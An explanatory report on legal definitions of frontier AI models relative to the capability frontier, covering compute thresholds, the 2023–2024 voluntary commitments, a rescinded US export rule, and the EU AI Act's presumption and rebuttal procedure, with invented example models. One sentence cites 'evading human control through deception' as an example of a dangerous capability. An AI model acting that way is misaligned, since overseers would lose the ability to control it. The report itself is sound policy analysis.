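# Defining regulated AI models relative to the current capability frontier

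## What does it mean to define a regulated AI model relative to the frontier?

A relative definition of a regulated AI model covers models according to how they compare with the capability frontier, which is the level reached by the best models existing at a stated date. When someone releases a better model, the frontier rises and the set of covered models changes, even though the text of the law does not. A fixed threshold, such as a test score or an amount of computing used in training, is more familiar and stays the same until someone amends it.

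Both devices apply to general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that term for AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one. Examples include the models behind chatbots that write letters, computer code and legal summaries. "Foundation model" has nearly the same meaning and refers to a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many uses. Neither term implies that a model is especially capable. Generality describes the range of tasks a model can perform, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, and "frontier AI" refers to the smaller group of models at or near the state of the art.

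Much AI regulation depends on how a system is used, with stricter duties for uses such as policing or running a power grid. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argued that this leaves a gap for the most advanced models. A developer cannot predict everything that a broad model will be able to do. Particular skills have appeared abruptly as models grew, and users have found others after release, for instance by telling a model to reason step by step. Safeguards against misuse can fail once the public has access. Models can also spread beyond the people given access to them. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, copies were on several websites within a week. If a dangerous ability can appear unexpectedly and then reach unsupervised users, a rule that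 applies only at the point of use comes too late. This is the reason for placing duties on the developer, starting before release. Few firms can afford to train the largest models, so a rule aimed at those models also spares most developers.

### Three ways to draw the line

The most common threshold is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. These are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the scale with one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB 53, enacted in 2025. The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its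 most heavily regulated category at a tenth of that, 10²⁵, though it also contains a comparison with the most advanced models.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also use 10²⁶. It would let a Commerce Department official raise that figure by regulation but not lower it, and would require a review at least every two years. The bill was still in committee in September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still described federal rules on frontier safety as proposals.

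Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it, and it tracks the cost of training, so a compute threshold spares small firms. But Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter, because it is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that the link between ever larger initial training runs and better models, on which most of these laws rely, has weakened.

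A legislator can instead fix a level of capability, usually measured with a benchmark, a standardised set of tasks or questions on which different models receive comparable scores. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes one attempt, the May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047. The draft covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that it would likely perform as well as a model trained with that much *in 2024*. Because the year never changes, this is a fixed threshold, even though it is worded as a comparison with other models. Legislators later replaced the capability test with a cost floor of $100 million, and the governor vetoed the bill. Capability is closer than compute to what regulators care about, but it is much harder to measure, and nobody can measure it until the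 model exists.

The remaining way to define a regulated model is to compare it with the best existing model. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, take this approach. They concern highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed threshold for compute or model size, and accepts that the boundary will move.

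In practice, relative definitions differ less from compute thresholds than they seem to, because legislators often choose a fixed number with the frontier in mind. When the drafters of SB 1047 and of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since revoked) chose 10²⁶, the most capable models had used 5 × 10²⁵ or less, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* still placed 10²⁶ above the frontier, 10²⁵ at it and 10²⁴ below it. But the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ in 2025, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold will cover models further and further behind the frontier. A relative definition instead sets the distance from the frontier in law and lets the number change.

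### Four choices in every relative definition

To turn "as good as the best" into a rule that anyone can apply, its drafters have to decide what to measure, which model to compare against, how large a gap to allow, and on what date to make the comparison.

The frontier can be measured by test scores or by other quantities. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) allows it to be defined by training compute, model size, amount of training data or expected capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, uses a broad suite of general benchmarks, but acknowledges that this definition could exclude a model that was trained on unusual data and is dangerous in one field but scores poorly overall.

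The reference model is the model that sets the threshold. It can be the single most capable model, or a group of models can be used instead. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) compares a model with the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and notes that such an average involves many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

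The margin is how far below the reference a model may fall and still be covered. A "match or exceed" rule allows no margin, while *Frontier AI Auditing* allows one year. Other drafters might prefer to set the margin in points on a scale, places in a ranking, or a factor of compute. These units do not convert neatly into one another. A year of slow progress amounts to only a few points, so a slowdown would leave very few systems within a one-year margin.

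The definition also depends on when the regulator compares models. A regulator could compare each model with its rivals once, on the day of its release, and the result would be permanent. If the regulator repeats the comparison, a model can exit, or lose its covered status, without having changed.

A hypothetical example shows how the choices work together. Suppose only three models exist, and a law covers every model that scores within 10 points of the best one on a composite capability index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The regulator compares the models every January 1 and July 1.

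| Model | Released | Score | 1 January (line at 140) | 1 July (line at 146) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | November | 142 | covered | not covered |
| Alder | December | 150 | covered | covered |
| Cedar | June | 156 | not yet released | covered |

Birch has the same capabilities in July as it had in January, but the law no longer covers it because Cedar's release raised the threshold by six points. Under a fixed threshold of 140, the law would have covered all three models from their release onwards.

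Small changes to the law's wording would also have kept Birch covered. The average of the three scores in July is 149.3, so a threshold ten points below the average would be 139.3, just under Birch's score. If the law had compared each model only on its release day, Birch would have qualified in November as the best model at the time and stayed covered permanently. The Frontier Model Forum's wording, applied using the index, would have kept Birch covered until December, when Alder completes its first year on the market. If the law had measured skill at finding software vulnerabilities instead of general ability, we could not tell from the table which models were covered.

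### At the cutting edge, or above a level of danger

In 2023 two policy research organisations, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Center for a New American Security, ran a series of workshops on how to define frontier AI in law. Toner and Fist, who wrote up their own conclusions from the workshops, noticed that people used "frontier AI" to mean either models at or beyond the current cutting edge of AI capability or any model above a certain threshold of riskiness.

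The cutting-edge class can be a "thin" frontier, containing only models with unprecedented capabilities or scale, or a "thicker" one that also includes some systems behind the very best. Both move over time. In the invented case, Cedar alone makes up the thin frontier in July, and the ten-point margin thickens it enough to include Alder. The riskiness class, by contrast, would over the years come to include models far behind the state of the art. Toner and Fist thought this a poor match for the ordinary sense of "frontier", but they could see its appeal because the possibility of severe harm is why anyone proposes to regulate these models.

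They still judged the cutting-edge definition more feasible, largely because of what they thought a government could usefully require at the time. Agencies had little expertise, and there were no agreed safety tests. A registry looked ready to use, and developers would report to it the compute, data, test results and risk practices behind their newest models. If the main duty is to tell the government things it does not know, it makes sense to place that duty on developers of the models about which least is known. It is less clear that their preference would carry over from this modest rule to one that required developers to guard a model against theft or keep it off the market.

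Anderljung and colleagues considered stronger measures, including licences and not deploying a model at all. They defined frontier AI as any advanced foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities" grave enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Their examples include enabling a non-expert to design and synthesise a new biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. They wanted to regulate development only where the possible harm was so serious that remedies after the event would not be enough. That aim leads fairly directly to defining the regulated class by risk.

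The word "could" matters in their definition because many of the duties they proposed fall on a developer before anyone has established what the model can do. A definition limited to models with proven dangerous capabilities would apply too late. Regulators still need a way to identify models that might be dangerous, and for this Anderljung and colleagues looked to the frontier. They thought no model deployed as of mid-2023 had capabilities of that severity, but since nobody could predict which model would be the first, they considered it prudent to assume that the next generation might. Regulators would therefore start at the frontier. Once they had identified some dangerous models, they could look for training runs likely to produce the same capabilities without reaching the state of the art, so the regulated class can extend well behind the frontier.

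They called frontier AI a "dynamic category", but their category changes for different reasons than one defined relative to the leading models. Better defences in society could take a model out of it, and a better understanding of the risks could redraw its boundary, regardless of who is leading. They also sketched an intermediate option, which would regulate only models that exceed the most capable ones that testing has shown *not* to be dangerous. That threshold moves when new evidence of safety comes in. It is hard to apply because a new model may use less compute than a known safe one and still surpass it through a better algorithm, which is hard to establish beforehand. None of the options in their appendix fully satisfied them, and they acknowledged that their own definition was too imprecise for a binding rule.

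The two classes reflect two reasons for regulating, both given by Shevlane and colleagues. More capable models can do more things, which opens more ways to cause harm, and novel models are less well understood. Novelty depends on what people know about a model, so it fades as they study it. American chemicals law regulates on this basis. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already in manufacture, and anything not on the list counts as new and needs permission. Absolute danger depends on what a model enables someone to do, regardless of what other models can do by then. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises lawmakers to choose the kind of threshold that suits the purpose of the rule. By that standard, a relative definition suits rules aimed at novelty better than rules aimed at absolute danger.

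## Which laws and commitments outside the EU already use such a definition?

Most relative definitions outside the EU appear in voluntary texts that companies and governments agreed in 2023 and 2024. The United States also wrote one into a binding export rule in January 2025, but dropped the rule before exporters had to comply. Small differences in the wording of these definitions can determine whether they cover one model or many.

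### Better than the best

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the promises that mention particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". For such models, the companies promised to attack their own new models to find dangerous faults (red-teaming) and to publish reports on what the models can and cannot do. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, since anyone with a copy can run the model. Other promises, such as funding research on bias, don't concern particular models.

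The document contains no test for "overall more powerful", but it does list some of the released models that a new one would have to beat: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, plus DALL-E 2 for images. A company could at least compare its next model with GPT-4. Only released models count, so a stronger unreleased model would not raise the threshold.

The model-specific promises in the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in 2023 cover only models more capable than the existing frontier. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) pointed out that the promises excluded every system less capable than GPT-4 or equal to it, and apparently narrow systems too. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces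 Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), read them as applying only to the next generation of models. On either reading, the model-specific promises did not apply to any chatbot the public was using that summer.

Four of the seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) also founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The Forum used this definition to limit membership to organisations that develop and deploy such models.

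This is an odd membership requirement for a group with four founders. A model cannot exceed the most advanced existing models if it is one of them, so it has to be compared with earlier models. Even then, only one company can lead at a time. All four founders would qualify only if each had at some point released a model better than all earlier ones, and if a company kept its status after a rival overtook it. The announcement does not address either point.

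The Forum's current definition avoids the problem because a model need only outperform models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains that the Forum wanted to include a broader group than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute. The measure is also broader, because a model can qualify on either ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. A model with middling general scores could still qualify if it were unusually good at, say, attacking computer networks.

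The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a second round of American commitments from September 2023, uses almost the same wording as the July round but compares new models with the most advanced one *produced by the company making the commitment*. Each signatory therefore has its own threshold. A company far behind OpenAI would still have to red-team its next flagship, because that model would be more capable than its predecessor. A small, cheap model from the industry leader would not be covered if it was weaker than the leader's own best model, even if it was stronger than anything its competitors sold.

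This version is much easier to apply, since a company can test both models itself. But it measures whether a model is new for the company rather than for the world. A firm might carefully study a model that resembles ones its rivals released a year earlier. That is reasonable to want from a new entrant, but it has little to do with the capability frontier. The text also leaves open how to treat a company's first model, when there is no earlier one to compare it with.

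### "Match or exceed" and "today's"

*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines frontier AI as very capable models with a broad range of uses that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The word "match" brings in the current leader and any model that equals it. The July wording did not cover a model that only equalled GPT-4.

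The British paper also drops image generators, which the White House had included. It excludes DALL·E 3 as too narrow, along with AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), adopted at the summit with the support of 28 countries and the EU, keeps "match or exceed" and "today's" but adds "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. It is unclear how the comparison applies to narrow AI. A system that only designs proteins can never match the range of a chatbot, so presumably it should be compared with others in its own field. The ambiguity mattered little because the declaration states shared concerns and gives no company a specific duty.

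People who applied the phrase "frontier AI" in 2023 disagreed about whether it covered the best-known models. The British paper gives the models underlying ChatGPT as its first example of frontier AI. Gradient Institute (2023), a research organisation advising on the same summit, used nearly the same definition but concluded that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4, the models then behind the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, qualified. Its definition also required that a model could have dangerous capabilities, as the one by Anderljung and colleagues did, which may explain part of the disagreement.

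The Gradient Institute has the better case on GPT-3.5, even without the extra condition. The British paper reports that GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions while GPT-4 scored around the human median, so GPT-3.5 did not match GPT-4 on the paper's own evidence. GPT-4 is harder to exclude because it was one of the leading models that the White House had named in July, so it necessarily matches a leading model.

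The word "today's" is also ambiguous. To a reader in 2026, it could mean the most advanced models of 2026 or those of autumn 2023, when the government published the paper. On the second reading, the definition sets a fixed threshold at roughly the level of GPT-4, and more models pass it each year. Two pieces of evidence favour the first reading, on which the threshold moves. The paper says that frontier systems may in future rest on a technology other than language models, which suggests a class that keeps changing. The Government Office for Science, using the same definition in its own paper, also described which models the definition covered "as of October 2023", as if the answer could change later. Neither point would settle a legal dispute. The word "current" in the White House commitments is ambiguous in the same way, but there the list of named models makes a fixed threshold more plausible.

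At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies signed a version without "today's". Sixteen organisations, including Samsung, Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, were the first to agree to it, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. The commitments define frontier AI as matching or exceeding the capabilities "present in the most advanced models". They give no date for this comparison, so the natural reading is that the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve.

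The Seoul text also covers "models or systems", where a system is a model together with the software around it. The British paper describes how tools such as web browsers, and programs that help a model plan its steps, can raise performance without changing the model. A company could therefore add good software to a model somewhat behind the leaders and get a system that matches them.

The definition matters much more in the Seoul commitments than in the earlier texts, because every reference to a model or system in the commitments means a frontier one. Signatories promised to assess the risks of these models before deployment and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The comparison with other models only determines which models the promises cover,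 while what a company must then do depends on an absolute level of danger. On a strict reading, a signatory whose best model trails the leaders has promised nothing about that model, however dangerous it is.

### The same model under each wording

Suppose a company releases a model as capable as GPT-4 in November 2023, while GPT-4 is still the best model available. In November 2025, long after better models have appeared, another company releases a model slightly more capable than GPT-4. Each is the best model its maker has produced. The table applies every wording to both models, even those written after a model's release.

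| Text | Model must be compared with | Equal to GPT-4, November 2023 | Slightly better than GPT-4, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | released models such as GPT-4 | no | only if "current" means July 2023 |
| Frontier Model Forum, founding definition | most advanced existing models | no | only if "currently" means 2023 |
| White House, September 2023 | the maker's own best model | yes | yes |
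| UK paper and Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "today's" most advanced models | yes | only if "today" means autumn 2023 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | most advanced models | yes | no |
| Frontier Model Forum, present definition | models in wide use for 12 months | yes | no |

The first model shows the effect of "exceed". It can do everything the leader can do, but two of the six definitions exclude it because it arrived second. The case for excluding it is limited. If the reason for regulating is that nobody yet understands models this capable, it matters that developers and users have had eight months with GPT-4. But that experience would not reveal whether a second developer had trained its model differently or built poorer safeguards.

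The July commitments and the British definition cover the second model, which is two years behind the leaders, if the date is fixed, but exclude it if the date moves. With a fixed date, they would also cover almost every serious model released after it. The same sentence can therefore define either a very broad class or a very narrow one, and the wording does not settle which was meant.

### A line that open models set

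The only binding rule in this group, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), used a different reference model. The Bureau is the Commerce Department agency that administers American export controls. Its framework tightened the controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, restricted the export of model weights. The weight restriction applied to "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, but not to "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download.

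The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes an exemption for any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced model already published. In effect, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations or the compute used to train the leading open model, whichever was higher.

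Suppose the leading open model was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold stays at 10²⁶, so a company needs permission to export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. If another developer then publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, the threshold rises to that figure and the company no longer needs permission, although neither its model nor the regulation has changed. A new closed model would not have raised the threshold, however powerful it was.

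A separate test applied to closed models that a company made by training an open one further. It counted only the additional training. According to ArentFox Schiff, the limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. The percentage sets the limit when that model used more than 10²⁶ operations, as in the example above, where the limit is 7.5 × 10²⁵.

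Letting models drop out of regulation is easier to defend in this export control than in a safety law. The control was meant to keep dangerous capabilities from certain foreign actors, and restricting a closed model achieves little once a comparable one is free to download. Nobody can recall published weights, so it also makes sense that the threshold could rise but not fall. The weakness is that the control compared models by training operations. An open model that took the lead through better methods, without more compute, might not have raised the threshold, even though it would have made restricting weaker closed models just as pointless.

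Exporters would have had to work all this out themselves, with help from agency guidance or technical opinions from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. ArentFox Schiff suggested that they might find this difficult. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, with compliance due from May 15. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS began to rescind the rule on May 13, told its officials not to enforce it and said that a replacement would follow. The comparison with open models was therefore never tested in practice.

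### Fixed numbers and an unpublished test

American legislators have mostly avoided comparing models with the frontier. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as amended, Illinois's SB 315 and the draft federal Great American AI Act all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Whether these definitions covered the November 2023 model in the table would depend on how much compute its developer had used, not on GPT-4's capabilities or a rival's release.

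The federal executive returned to a capability-based definition in 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed an order that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), encourages developers to give the government early access to their models before release but says it is not intended to create a licensing system. The order uses the term "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency will run classified benchmarks. In *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), Alston & Bird expected those benchmarks and a voluntary framework still to be written to determine what the term means in practice.

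The administration completed the framework in August but did not plan to publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model qualifies by reaching a set score or by coming close enough to the leading model. If officials raised a classified score each time a better model appeared, it could work like a relative definition without any change to the order's public text.

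One of the few disclosed details of the framework is that it leaves out open-weight models. The export rule also exempted those models, but it used them to set the threshold for controlling other models, and nothing disclosed about the new framework shows it doing the same. The exemption may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that on August 4 officials told companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that they were considering extending the reviews to open-weight models.

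## How does the EU AI Act compare a model with the most advanced ones?

Unlike the abandoned American export rule, the EU's AI Act is in force, and its comparison with the most advanced models is binding law. The Act puts general-purpose models in two tiers. Every developer (or "provider") of such a model must produce some documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. Releasing a model as open source exempts its provider from some of the lighter duties but not from these additional ones.

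A model normally enters the upper tier because it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, and the Act's preamble repeats the definition, as the European Commission's *Recital 111* page shows. The wording is close to that of the Seoul commitments, except that the Act uses "recorded" where they use "present". That could mean that a capability counts only once somebody has measured and documented it, though the Act does not settle the point. Under that reading, a powerful model that a company keeps to itself would not raise the threshold for other companies.

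The definition of systemic risk depends on the same comparison. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, which can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. Read literally, this means that a model well behind the most advanced ones does not present a systemic risk, even if it could help someone do serious damage. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) likewise describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

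### Two ways into the category

Article 51(1) gives two ways for a model to qualify. Under the first, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the European Commission should judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. No official decision is necessary. In the Commission's view, a model belongs to the category, and its provider owes the extra duties, as soon as the model meets the condition.

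The second route requires a decision by the Commission, which can designate a model whose capabilities *or impact* are equivalent to those of a model on the first route. The Commission uses criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, and Recital 111 gives examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business customers and end users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy, and the tools it can use.

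The second route can cover a model that is no longer near the frontier, because it accepts impact as an alternative to capability. A chatbot two years out of date with a hundred million European users is a plausible candidate. But the Act still requires the model's impact to be "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, and it gives no method for comparing a number of users with a level of capability.

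### A fixed number inside a relative definition

Neither route gives a provider a figure to check, but Article 51(2) does. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so an authority can treat the model as having them until somebody shows otherwise. Exceeding the threshold is evidence that a model matches the most advanced ones, but the comparison with those models remains the definition, so the fixed threshold and the relative definition don't contradict each other.

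According to Recital 111, the compute count is cumulative and includes the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and the computing used to generate artificial training data. The recital describes the 10²⁵ threshold as "initial" and compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do.

The number and the definition can disagree in two directions:

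| | Matches the most advanced models | Trails them |
|---|---|---|
| **More than 10²⁵ operations** | in the category; provider must notify the Commission | presumed to be in the category unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| **10²⁵ operations or fewer** | in the category by definition, but no duty to notify | outside the category unless the Commission designates the model |

The lower left cell would include a model whose developer, using unusually efficient methods, matches the leaders with 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The model has high-impact capabilities, so the extra duties apply. But the Commission explains in a footnote to the Guidelines that, for now, a provider has to notify it only after passing the compute threshold or making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. This developer has done neither, so the Commission would have to notice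 the model itself, or hear about it from someone else, and then designate it.

Article 51(3) is meant to keep the compute threshold consistent with the definition. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art". Delegated acts let the Commission change details of a law without passing a new one. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators alongside compute. The European Commission (2025) reported that experts convened by its Joint Research Centre have worked on methods for this.

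The Commission writes in its questions and answers that under this provision it "must" adjust the threshold when necessary, but in its Guidelines that it "is empowered" to do so. The word "shall" in the provision supports the first description, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission considerable room to decide that an adjustment is not yet needed.

Article 51(3) also leaves open whether the compute threshold should go up or down. There is a reason to raise it because the leading developers use more compute with each generation, but also a reason to lower it because better algorithms let followers reach the same level with less. Under a relative definition, the threshold should be roughly the amount of compute at which a new model tends to match the leaders, which depends on both trends. A delegated act under Article 51(3) can change only the evidence, not the words "match or exceed" in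 Article 3.

### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will pass it. This is usually known beforehand, because developers of large models reserve computing capacity in advance. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts, and an estimate above 10²⁵ floating-point operations starts the two-week period. A provider with a lower estimate must keep tracking the total, because the Commission treats all the provider's later work on the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model planned at 9 × 10²⁴ could therefore pass the threshold through further training after its release.

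In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it reached that figure. Under Article 52(2), the provider may also argue there that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks despite meeting the requirement. The Guidelines distinguish two kinds of argument.

The provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which means that it does not match the most advanced models. Here the burden of producing evidence is on the provider. It should submit whatever it knows about the model's actual or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, it can forecast the results, for example by training smaller versions and extrapolating from them. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability:

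- the model's architecture, number of parameters and training techniques;
- the amount of training data and how the provider selected and processed it;
- the kinds of input and output, the tools the model will use, and how much text it can take in at once.

Alternatively, the provider can concede that the model is among the most advanced but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safeguards, whether in place or planned, as grounds for this argument, because it considers that the risk remains and the provider has to keep managing it. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens, for example, would help the provider meet its duties but would not exempt it from them.

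When a provider argues that its model trails the most advanced ones, the Commission asks whether the arguments are substantial enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so merely raising some doubt is not enough. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and a provider whose model is just over that threshold has a better case than one whose model is far above it. It also considers achieved or forecast benchmark scores and anything else that affects the model's capability.

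The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. It therefore compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. For the Commission's purposes, this settles the date of comparison, which the word "today's" left open in the British definition. The test in the Guidelines is whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, which suggests a group of leading models rather than a single one. The Guidelines do not name the models in this group or state how far behind a model must be to fall outside it.

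Most of the evidence comes from the provider that wants to avoid the duties. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) complains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has little power over the definitions it enforces. In her view, even the meaning of "frontier" depends partly on the providers' own criteria. This understates the Commission's legal powers, because it could prescribe benchmarks by delegated act and can run its own evaluations. The criticism fits the rebuttal procedure better, because until the Commission prescribes a test, each provider chooses which results to present and the Commission has to work out what is missing.

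### A rebuttal worked through

In this report's example of invented models, it is early in the year. Birch has scored 142 on the capability index and Alder 150, and Cedar is still months from release. Another company is planning a model called Hazel and expects to use 2 × 10²⁴ operations to generate artificial training data, 9 × 10²⁴ for the main training run and 1 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning. No single step passes the threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ does. The company completes this estimate on March 1, so it must notify the Commission by March 15, before the main run has begun.

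The company thinks Hazel will trail the leading models and wants to rebut the presumption. It has trained several small versions, and from their results it forecasts a score of 138, with a likely range of 134 to 142. It points out that Alder's developer used about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times as many as for Hazel. It helps the company's case that Hazel is only just over the threshold. The company leaves out its plans for strong safeguards because the Commission would disregard them.

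If only Alder counts as one of the most advanced models, the company's case looks good, because even the top of the range is eight points below Alder's score. If Birch also counts, the company may not have "manifestly" undermined the presumption, because the top of the range equals Birch's score. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines specify whether Birch counts. Waiting for Cedar, which will score 156 in June, would not help the company, because it must notify the Commission in March and the Commission makes the comparison as of that date.

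The Guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's decision, and submitting arguments does not suspend any duties, so the timing of the decision matters too. If the company generates its artificial data first, Hazel's total passes 10²⁵ when the main run is about nine-tenths complete, say in mid-June. If the Commission accepts the arguments in May, the extra duties never begin. If it accepts them in August, the company has the extra duties for about two months, until it learns of the decision.

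If the Commission is inclined to reject the company's arguments, it first sends a draft decision, and the company has the right to respond and to see the file. If the Commission then rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the company cannot delay them by making a weak case.

Even an acceptance is provisional. If Hazel scores 149, much better than forecast, the facts behind the decision will have changed substantially. The company must then notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. The Commission could also designate Hazel later under Annex XIII, for instance if the model became very widely used.

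### Designation, reassessment and the list

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. When it designates a model under Annex XIII, the extra duties begin on the day it informs the provider. It can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

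A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. Article 52(5), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, requires the request to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If the designation was based on the model's capabilities, the release of several better models would seem to be a new and objective reason. It would be a weak reason if the designation was based on the number of users, since better rivals do not by themselves reduce that number.

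The Act provides no equivalent request for a model that entered through the compute presumption. The provider can submit arguments with its notification, and the Guidelines describe no later opportunity. If a model matched the leaders when its provider notified the Commission but trailed them badly two years later, the provider could argue that the model no longer has high-impact capabilities, since the Commission itself expects the level that counts as high-impact to change. But it would have to do so outside any procedure the Guidelines provide. One would expect a changing definition to come with a regular procedure for removing models, but the Act offers one only for models that the Commission designated individually.

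The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. As of late 2026, it appears not to have published a list or announced any designations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which providers have notified the Commission, or whether any have persuaded it that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

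### The threshold in late 2026

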